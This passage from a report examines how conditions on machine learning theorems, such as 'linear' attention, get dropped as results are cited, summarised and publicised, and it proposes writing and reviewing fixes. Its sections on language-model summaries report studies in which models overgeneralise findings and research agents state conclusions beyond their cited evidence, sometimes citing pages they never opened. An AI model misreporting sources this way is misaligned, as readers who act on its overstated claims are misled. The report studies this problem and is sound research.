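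This inference can fail because people can copy a reference to a paper they have read. A copied error shows where the reference came from, but not whether the author read the paper. For example, a survey that Dai co-wrote lists his own paper under its old title.

Qualifiers could also get lost when people read only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. The study used one model and a small set of journals from one publisher. *RIGOURATE* (2026) points to authors' incentive to attract readers with eye-catching abstracts and introductions.

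Machine learning abstracts also seem to have become less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) counted ten hedging words, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", and found that they fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use. We would expect this drop if authors were using these models to write, but the count doesn't show who or what removed the hedges.

Reliance on abstracts can't explain every case. Akyürek and colleagues qualified their abstract carefully, and Zewe overstated the result even after interviewing Akyürek.

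### The demand for explanations of large models

Many people want to know how ChatGPT works, and a theorem about a small model may be the closest available answer. The forum writer who misread von Oswald's paper had expected to learn from it how GPT does gradient descent.

Demand for strong claims can lead writers to drop a qualifier even when the source states it carefully. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe a paper that claimed better-than-human performance only on ImageNet, an image-classification test. Popular articles still described image classifiers as "surpassing human abilities". Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that the press and investors reward such claims. In Lipton's experience, media coverage of a startup's research sometimes attracted investors. But they add that it may be hard to tell whether loose writing about chatbots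 attracted investors or investors encouraged the loose writing.

A simpler habit of overgeneralising might produce the same pattern. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation papers generalise from the model tested to "AI" as a class. In its example, the missing qualifier is that the researchers tested a small version of GPT-4o with reasoning switched off and no tools or web search. The researchers who wrote these abstracts widened their claims even though they were reporting test results, not looking for a theory of how large models work. We could learn more by checking whether authors also widen results about architectures unknown to the public.

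### Theorems and the prose around them

Readers who trust a proof may extend that trust to the informal sentences around it. Lipton and Steinhardt use the economist Paul Romer's term "mathiness" for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without making clear how they connect.

One of their examples is the paper that introduced the Adam training method. It includes a theorem that Adam converges when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but the paper is mainly about non-convex losses. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. The theorem had added authority but little evidence to the case for using Adam, which was based on Adam's performance in experiments.

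In Lipton and Steinhardt's second example, a paper on training neural networks cites work in physics for the claim that, in high dimensions, the local minima of certain random functions are likely to have an error "very close to that of the global minimum". This could mean that the gap disappears as the number of dimensions grows, which would be an asymptotic result, or that the gap is small for typical settings, which would be a calculation at particular sizes. They think it partly means the second.

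Lipton and Steinhardt also give examples from their own work. Steinhardt says a mathematical discussion in one of his papers had "limited relevance" to the algorithm it accompanied. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced researcher told him that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth.

Equivalence papers can also be used to support conclusions that their proofs don't contain. Domingos did this when he said "a theorem is a theorem" to defend his claim about memorisation.

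However, Lipton and Steinhardt hand-picked their examples and call their account of the causes speculation. They did not measure whether equations make readers trust the surrounding prose. Another of their cases suggests that a claim can spread just as well without a theorem. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a technique for training deep networks, said that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", but never specified how to measure that shift. A later paper called it "well-known" that the shift makes deep networks hard to train, although other research suggests that the explanation of batch normalisation may be wrong.

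### From conjecture to fact

The batch normalisation story fits an older account of how scientific claims change with use. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar sorted scientists' statements into five types, from open speculation to facts that nobody bothers to mention. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conjecture | Perhaps in-context learning is gradient descent. |
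| 2 | Claim that needs more evidence | Early experiments suggest that in-context learning is gradient descent. |
| 3 | Claim with a source | Smith reported that in-context learning is gradient descent. |
| 4 | Accepted fact | In-context learning is gradient descent. |
| 5 | Fact taken for granted | We measured the step size of in-context learning. |

As scientists build on a statement, they tend to leave out the words that describe where it came from and how certain it is. In their paper on words that signal uncertainty, Chen and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Horn, who found that scientists often omit hedges when they paraphrase claims. Chen and colleagues also note that a citation is a kind of hedge because it shifts responsibility to the original author. A writer who cites a source for a bold claim may feel that it needs no further qualification.

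A claim may also harden because the evidence for it has improved, which is how Small and colleagues interpreted the fall in hedging over time. A more basic problem is that Latour and Woolgar's types describe a statement's status, while a theorem's conditions are part of the statement itself. "With suitable weights, a linear attention layer takes a gradient step on linear regression" can pass from conjecture to accepted fact without losing a word. Hardening could explain why "hypothesis" disappeared from accounts of Akyürek's work, but it doesn't explain the loss of "linear".

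### Summaries written by language models

Language models often broaden claims when they summarise research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models on 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and some of those models on 100 full medical articles. They coded 4,900 summaries, counting a conclusion as generalised if it made a generic claim, used the present tense or recommended an action.

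Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B contained generalised conclusions more often than the medical abstracts they summarised, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion.

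For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries experts wrote for clinicians. They describe the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, based on an odds ratio of 4.85. But when an outcome is common, an odds ratio overstates how many times more often it occurs. They similarly report "39 times" for LLaMA 3.3 70B, although 89 of its summaries under the simplest prompt had generalised conclusions, compared with 20 of the 100 medical abstracts, or about four and a half times as many. Spitale and Germani repeat "nearly five times more likely", although both papers give the odds ratio in brackets.

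Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that abstracts are unusually cautious and that readers expect a summary to interpret somewhat. The coding does combine changes of very different importance. DeepSeek's change from "was associated" to "is associated" in its summary of a weight-loss surgery study counted as a generalisation. LLaMA came much closer to dropping the condition of a theorem when it called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "effective and safe" for young people and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

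The coding also fits theorems poorly, because authors normally state them in the present tense. "Linear transformers are RNNs" would count as generalised even though it keeps the condition "linear", so these rates don't measure how often models drop conditions from equivalence results.

Grawitch tried the same prompts on newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude and did not reliably see the effect, but he used only one article and calls the test anecdotal. Larger studies of newer models find related problems. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by having them rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. On one task, a model changed the expressed certainty in 75% of its outputs. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When a version of Claude 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences repeatedly, the share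 with increased certainty grew from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five.

This study used another language model to rate certainty. Its ratings were closer to the average human rating than a typical person's were, but people agreed with each other only weakly. A measure of certainty could also easily miss the loss of a qualifier such as "linear".

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, come closer to measuring lost conditions. They took the main conclusions from reports by seven AI systems and searched the cited documents for evidence that supported, limited or contradicted each one. An automated judge then scored, from 1 to 5, how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues treat scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 23–32% of conclusions from two GPT-5.6 systems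 reached that level, as did 45–54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research.

One of the GPT-5.6 systems opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues suggest that limited reading contributes to the problem. But that system was among the two most careful, so limited reading probably doesn't explain most of the differences between systems.

Language models can sometimes identify the differences they leave out. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) describes models overstating how much of a research question an existing paper had answered. When asked to check the papers separately, the models rejected 31 of 34 such claims.

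Machine summaries may make the loss of qualifiers more common, but they can't have started it, because Leshno and Schocken had already dropped Hornik's condition on the number of units by 1991.

### When shortening does no harm

Every summary omits something, and a short statement is often all that someone needs. Spitale and Germani express the value of a summary of length $L$ as

$$V(L)=\frac{R(L)\,U(L)}{C(L)},$$

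where $R$ is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, $C$ is the attention it takes to read, and $U$ is whether the reader can act on it. Shortening at first saves more effort than it loses in content, so the value rises. Past some point the conditions are gone, $U$ collapses and so does the value. The formula is an illustration and they have not fitted it to data, but it shows why no single length suits everyone. "Transformers are RNNs" may be enough for a researcher who is deciding what to read, but it is too short for an engineer who is choosing a model for long documents.

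Specialists can often fill in a familiar condition such as "linear", so omitting it is easier to defend than omitting a less familiar one, such as how far apart the patterns in a Hopfield network must be. Spitale and Germani argue that a finding's conditions are part of the finding, and that even informed readers can't always fill them in. They also acknowledge that without a short summary, people would often not read about the work at all.

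Bold claims can also attract useful tests. The claim by Dai and colleagues that language models "secretly perform gradient descent" prompted critical tests by Deutch, Shen and their colleagues. A paper whose title mentioned only linear attention might have received less scrutiny. Early readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's paper similarly suggested that research might progress faster with noisier papers, just as gradient descent often converges faster with noisier steps. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that this argument has some merit, but reply that higher standards often require only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. But a bold claim can be hard to test if it is vague. Shen and colleagues first had to specify which models and tasks the equivalence was supposed to cover.

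Dropping a qualifier is harmless shortening if the later argument still works when the qualifier is put back, and an upgrade if it doesn't. Suppose someone writes, "Transformers are RNNs, so it is worth designing attention layers with a fixed-size memory." Adding "with linear attention" after "Transformers" leaves this argument intact. The same addition breaks the argument in "Transformers are RNNs, so this chatbot must overwrite the start of a long document", because the chatbot probably uses softmax attention. Both sentences start with the same words, so a coder would have to read the rest of the argument to tell them apart.

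By this test, Cao and colleagues' omission was harmless. The software developers' post was an upgrade, because it inferred almost unlimited context from the Hopfield capacity theorem, and that inference needs conditions that a real prompt may not meet. An upgrade can still lead to a sound decision, as Bal and Sengupta's experiment suggests.

The person who shortens a claim usually can't apply this test, because the later argument doesn't exist yet. Spitale and Germani worry that summaries made for one purpose, such as deciding which papers to read, will later end up in a grant proposal or a clinical guideline. They present this as a prediction, since nobody has yet followed a machine-written summary from its original question to its final use. Similarly, a shortened claim that may do no harm in an introduction could become a premise for a later author who never saw the omitted condition.

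## Writing and reviewing practices that keep the qualifier

Machine learning conferences already have rules against overclaiming, but these mostly concern what authors say about their own results. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, authors fill in a checklist for every paper. The first question is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope", wording that appears in both NeurIPS (2022) and NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist* (2026). Another question is whether each theoretical result comes with "the full set of assumptions and a complete (and correct) proof".

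Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) answer yes to both questions in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. They study TRAK, which approximates a model with a kernel machine to trace its predictions back to individual training examples. Their main theorems require the model to have fewer parameters than training examples, which rules out many modern networks. They state this condition in the introduction but not in the abstract, where they write that TRAK "preserves the separation" between examples with large and small influence. In their checklist answer, they write more carefully that the approximations "can preserve" this separation "under the stated assumptions".

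NeurIPS lets authors state important assumptions in "the abstract and/or introduction", so Tong and colleagues have followed the rule, but someone who reads only the abstract still misses the condition.

ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by the main computational linguistics conferences, uses a checklist to ask authors to point out strong assumptions, such as "asymptotic approximations only held locally", and to reflect on the scope of their claims. It also asks reviewers, in its guidelines, whether a paper's claim is "appropriately scoped". Accepted papers now include the completed checklist as an appendix (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025), so readers can compare an author's answers with the abstract.

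Neither checklist has a question about whether authors state other people's results at the strength that was proved. NeurIPS comes closest by asking authors to properly reference any theorem their proof relies on, but this doesn't cover how they word the theorem. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) mention citations only as a way to judge originality. The NeurIPS handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) makes authors responsible for all their text and references, and treats citations of non-existent papers as a violation of the code of conduct. An overstated sentence about a real paper presumably falls under the same general responsibility, but nobody is specifically assigned to look for one.

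Fang and colleagues examined the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI. None of the guidelines explains how to check that a citation supports its claim. ICLR tells reviewers to look up "any related work and citations that will help you comprehensively evaluate" the paper. Fang and colleagues quote this instruction accurately, but later overstate it by describing it as encouraging reviewers to examine whether citations "appropriately support the associated claims".

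### Titles, abstracts and sentences to cite

The easiest way for authors to protect a condition is to put it in the title or the first sentence of the abstract. "Transformers are RNNs", for example, could have been titled "Linear Transformers are RNNs". Reviewers can ask for this change after acceptance at NeurIPS, which allows edits to the title and abstract that do not "substantially differ from the original submission". The change adds a word or two and makes the title slightly less striking. It can also fail, since a title rarely has room for more than one condition, and the press overstated the result from Akyürek and colleagues despite their careful abstract.

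NeurIPS also asks for a one-paragraph, jargon-free summary of each accepted paper for the general public. Authors may be tempted to leave out "linear attention" because few readers will know the term, but they could replace it with "a simplified version of the transformer".

Authors can also write a sentence for others to quote. For the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, it might be: "For prompts with a given number of examples, there are weights with which a linear attention layer takes one gradient descent step on linear regression." Writing it takes a few minutes, although a paper with several results would need several sentences. If this fails, it will probably be because other authors paraphrase the sentence, as they usually do with sources, and drop a condition. Quoting it would avoid this.

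Including the theorem number in a citation would make the paraphrase easier to check. In the survey by Fang and colleagues, 63% of reviewers said they had difficulty finding the exact statement a citation refers to. Theorem numbers can change between a preprint and the published version, so the citation must also specify the version.

In the text itself, authors can use different wording for what an architecture can do, what it learns to do, and what a particular model does:

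- There are weights with which a linear attention layer takes a gradient step.
- After training on regression problems, a linear attention layer takes a gradient step.
- This language model takes gradient steps when it reads a prompt.

"There are weights with which" is longer than "can" and makes the text somewhat repetitive, but it avoids the ambiguity in the lecture slide's claim that LLMs "can learn a small linear model". The distinction will still be lost if the writer puts "transformers perform gradient descent" in the conclusion.

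### Three overstated sentences, rewritten

Adding a few words is often enough to make a claim accurate. The original wordings below come from the survey by Mao and colleagues, the Machine Learning Times headline about Domingos's theorem, and the abstract of "Hopfield Networks is All You Need".

| Original | Rewritten | Extra words |
|---|---|---|
| "ICL implements a gradient descent vector to achieve successful function learning" | With suitable weights, linear attention takes gradient descent steps to fit a linear function | 3 |
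| "Gradient Descent Models Are Kernel Machines" | Gradient descent models are approximately kernel sums with input-dependent coefficients | 4 |
| "retrieves the pattern with one update" | retrieves well-separated patterns with one update | 0 |

The first rewritten sentence no longer supports the survey's next passage, which introduces research on real language models. Mao and colleagues would have to give another reason for connecting the result to that research. Writing accurately creates this extra work, but it also shows where the argument has a gap.

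The rewritten kernel sentence drops the term "kernel machine" because the coefficients, which in that sentence include the untrained model's output, depend on the input. A kernel machine's coefficients do not, so restoring "approximately" to the headline would not be enough. When a result lacks part of the definition of the thing named in its title, the title needs a different noun, because no qualifier can make it accurate.

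The Hopfield sentence is still slightly imprecise, because the required separation between patterns depends on the inverse temperature and the starting point. But readers can see from it that there is a condition to look up.

### A table for surveys

Survey authors can list the conditions of each equivalence result in a table like this one:

| Result | Weights | Size | Architecture | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
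| Von Oswald and colleagues, construction | Chosen by hand | One layer per gradient step, known prompt length | Linear attention | Linear regression |
| Akyürek and colleagues, main experiments | Trained on the task | 16 layers | Standard transformer | Linear regression |
| Jacot and colleagues, theorem | Random, then trained | Width goes to infinity | Smooth activation, $1/\sqrt n$ scaling | Fitting a fixed training set |
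| Ramsauer and colleagues, match with attention | Any | Any | One softmax attention operation, with values computed from the keys | Any |
| Shen and colleagues, comparison with fine-tuning | Pretrained on text | 7 billion parameters | LLaMA-7B | Four text classification datasets |

Only the last row describes a pretrained language model. A survey can easily obscure this by describing all five results in consecutive paragraphs about "transformers" or "neural networks".

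The table takes time to prepare because the author has to find each condition in the source. A survey of 100 results would need 400 entries, and some would be wrong. Zhou and colleagues' survey already has such a table, and it puts Deutch's tests of pretrained models in the wrong category. Even a correct table doesn't stop the author from dropping the conditions later in the text. But it gives reviewers a short list to compare with the text, and other researchers can correct one entry without rereading the whole survey.

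### What reviewers could ask

Reviewers can't check every citation. Fang and colleagues report that the average paper at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, had more than 80 references in 2024. Of the 203 reviewers they surveyed, 178 named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations.

It is more realistic to ask reviewers to identify the one or two cited results that the paper depends on and consider which grade of equivalence the argument needs. ICML already tells reviewers who notice a missing reference to consider whether including it would change the paper's conclusions. Reviewers can ask the same question about a missing condition.

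A reviewer of Bal and Sengupta's paper could have asked whether the patterns in their network were far enough apart for the one-step retrieval guarantee to apply. Bal and Sengupta could then have measured the separation, or relied on their experiment instead of the theorem. A reviewer of Cao and colleagues' paper could have settled the same question in less than a minute, because nothing in their proofs depends on one-step retrieval.

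This practice would miss many upgrades in introductions. Authors often cite equivalence results as background, and reviewers in the survey reported checking background citations less thoroughly than citations of methods or theory. Some reviewers also lack the expertise to notice a missing condition. One told Fang and colleagues that "90% of the citations can't be verified" by someone who doesn't know the field well.

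Adding the question to the guidelines also might not change what reviewers do. Of the 188 surveyed reviewers who said they consult guidelines, 95 had seen no mention of checking citations, and only 14 had seen detailed instructions. Reviewers who were more aware of the guidelines reported checking more citations, but this may be because conscientious people both read guidelines and check citations. Fewer than 5% of the researchers invited to the survey completed it, so those who did may care about citations more than most.

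### Correcting the record as well as the paper

An author who corrects a title should change it everywhere at once. Reiter (2026), in *Please follow the rules for ARR ACL papers*, quotes a rule from the computer vision conference CVPR, which asks authors to check whether a preprint has since appeared in a peer-reviewed venue and to cite that version. He supports the practice because published versions often include improvements that reviewers required.

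An author citing Dai and colleagues could follow this rule and still use the old title, because the publisher's citation record still has it. The correction therefore has to cover the PDF, the publisher's record and the preprint listing. This should take little time, but it won't change the copies already in other researchers' reference files.

A correction may also come too late to change how people understand a result. Fang and colleagues give the example of the design researcher Don Norman, whose account of "affordances" (roughly, the actions an object makes possible) departed from the psychologist James Gibson's original concept. Norman later published a correction, but other authors kept repeating the misinterpretation.

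### Claims that software can read

Clark, Ciccarese and Goble designed micropublications partly to make claims easier to trace to their evidence. A micropublication is a structured record that software can read. The simplest form contains a statement and its source. Fuller ones add the supporting data, methods and references, and any claims that challenge the statement. A record for the result by von Oswald and colleagues could link the statement to the construction and to Shen and colleagues' later objections. Another author could then cite the record for that one claim instead of the whole paper.

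Someone has to create and maintain these records, and authors may see little benefit until many others use them. The format also can't ensure that the statement is accurate. If an author enters "transformers perform gradient descent", the record will preserve the claim without its qualifier and make it easier to cite.

Proof assistants, such as Lean, are stricter. They are programs that check every step of a proof, so the author has to state each condition in a formal language. Let $A_W(p)$ be the prediction of a linear attention layer with weights $W$ on a prompt $p$, and let $G_\eta(p)$ be the prediction after one gradient step of size $\eta$ from zero on the average error. If $P_N$ is the set of regression prompts with $N$ examples, the existence result is

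$$\forall N\ \ \forall\eta\ \ \exists W\ \ \forall p\in P_N:\quad A_W(p)=G_\eta(p).$$

In words, for every prompt length and step size, there are weights that work for all prompts of that length. If we move $\exists W$ in front of $\forall N$, the statement means that one set of weights works for every prompt length. This is false, as the earlier case of repeated examples in the prompt showed. "There are weights with which linear attention takes a gradient step" could mean either version, but the formal statement has only one meaning, and the program would reject any attempted proof of the false version.

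The main drawback is the time it takes to write a proof in this form. Authors could save time by formalising only the statement, which Lean allows, but Lean then can't confirm that the statement is true. Even a complete formal proof doesn't prevent people from describing the result misleadingly. An author can define "transformer" as a stack of linear attention layers, prove a theorem about it, and name the theorem "transformers are gradient descent". Lean would accept this because it checks the proof against the definitions, not against what readers understand by the name.

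### Automatic citation checking

Automatic tools could check every citation, which reviewers can't. Their easiest task is finding references to papers that don't exist. Fang and colleagues cite an analysis that found such references in about 300 of roughly 17,000 computational linguistics papers from 2024 and 2025. A tool that only does this would have missed all the overstated citations discussed in this report, because the papers they cite are real.

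Fang and colleagues conclude from earlier work that current tools can help with non-existent references but can't yet verify that a source supports a claim. They also cite a test in which a language model agent built by Press and colleagues had to identify which paper a passage was citing. Its accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 69.7% for people. This result is easy to mistake for a measure of verification, but the task didn't require judging whether the passage described the paper correctly. The agent dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

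A single accuracy figure can be misleading even when a citation checker is tested on the right task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper has 80 citations and 8 of them overstate their source. A checker that approved everything would be 90% accurate without finding any overstatements. A more useful checker might find 6 of the 8 but also flag 10% of the other 72, or about 7. Slightly more than half of its warnings would be wrong, but someone would have to read only about 13 citations instead of 80. Developers should therefore report separately how many overstatements a checker finds and how many accurate citations it flags.

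The checker also needs to read the part of the source that states the condition, because an overstated citation can match an abstract that omits it, as the abstract by Ramsauer and colleagues does. When Fang and colleagues asked reviewers what tools would be useful, the most common request, from 72 of the 203, was for one that finds the supporting passage in the source.

For now, authors can use these tools more freely than reviewers can. NeurIPS lets reviewers use only a language model that it provides, and only for certain papers, because submissions are confidential. Authors may use any tool before they submit, as long as they take responsibility for the result.

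### Evidence from health news

The closest evidence on whether more careful wording survives repetition comes from health news. A 2014 study by Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the corresponding research papers and 668 related news stories. About a third of the press releases made stronger causal claims than the papers did. When a press release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. This difference suggests that much of the exaggeration enters before journalists start writing, but some findings may be easier to exaggerate at every stage. Exaggeration did not seem to bring more coverage.

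Adams, Sumner and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2019. Nine press offices supplied 312 press releases on health research. The researchers suggested changes to some of them so that the headline and main claim matched the strength of the evidence. Others received an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. Some received both changes, and a control group received neither.

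News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had assigned the press release to wording that better fit the evidence, and in 52% when they had not. The difference was small partly because press offices did not always accept the changes and had also started to write control-group releases more cautiously. When the researchers grouped press releases by their actual wording, the figures were 60% and 32%, but that comparison is less reliable because it is not randomized. Press releases with better-matched claims were no less likely to receive coverage.

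These results give some reason to correct a claim early, in the abstract or press release. But they may not carry over to equivalence results, because adding "with linear attention" limits what a claim covers, whereas changing "causes" to "is linked to" weakens the verb. Journalists may also copy a press release's wording more closely than researchers who cite a theorem copy its wording.

A conference could test these practices. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing process, so it could randomly select half of its accepted theory papers and ask their authors to provide a sentence for others to cite. After two years, coders could compare how often citations of the two groups drop a condition. They would probably need more citing sentences than the sample size calculated earlier, because sentences about the same paper tend to resemble each other.

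### When caution hides the result

A specific condition is more useful to readers than extra hedges. "Some forms of attention may, under certain conditions, behave somewhat like gradient descent" is cautious, but it doesn't name a single condition and hides the fact that there is an exact proof. "With suitable weights, linear attention takes gradient descent steps to fit a linear function" has no hedges and describes the finding more fully. Understating a result is also a mistake, and it could lead someone to spend months proving something already known.

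A complete list of conditions can also hide the main point. The theorem by Jacot and colleagues takes the widths to infinity one layer at a time, and requires a particular scaling, a smooth activation function and a bounded training time. An abstract that listed all of these before the result would lose many readers. It seems sensible to start with the conditions that readers' own networks are least likely to meet, or that determine the main conclusion. For this theorem, those are infinite width and the scaling. Smoothness can wait for the main text, since Jacot and colleagues suspected it was unnecessary.

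Adding a condition may put authors at a disadvantage. DeJesus and colleagues found that readers judged psychology results more important when the summary was generic, and NeurIPS reviewers score every paper for significance. The conference tells reviewers that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations, but a reviewer might still find the title "Linear Transformers are RNNs" less exciting than "Transformers are RNNs". A rule requiring every submission to name its conditions would reduce this disadvantage.
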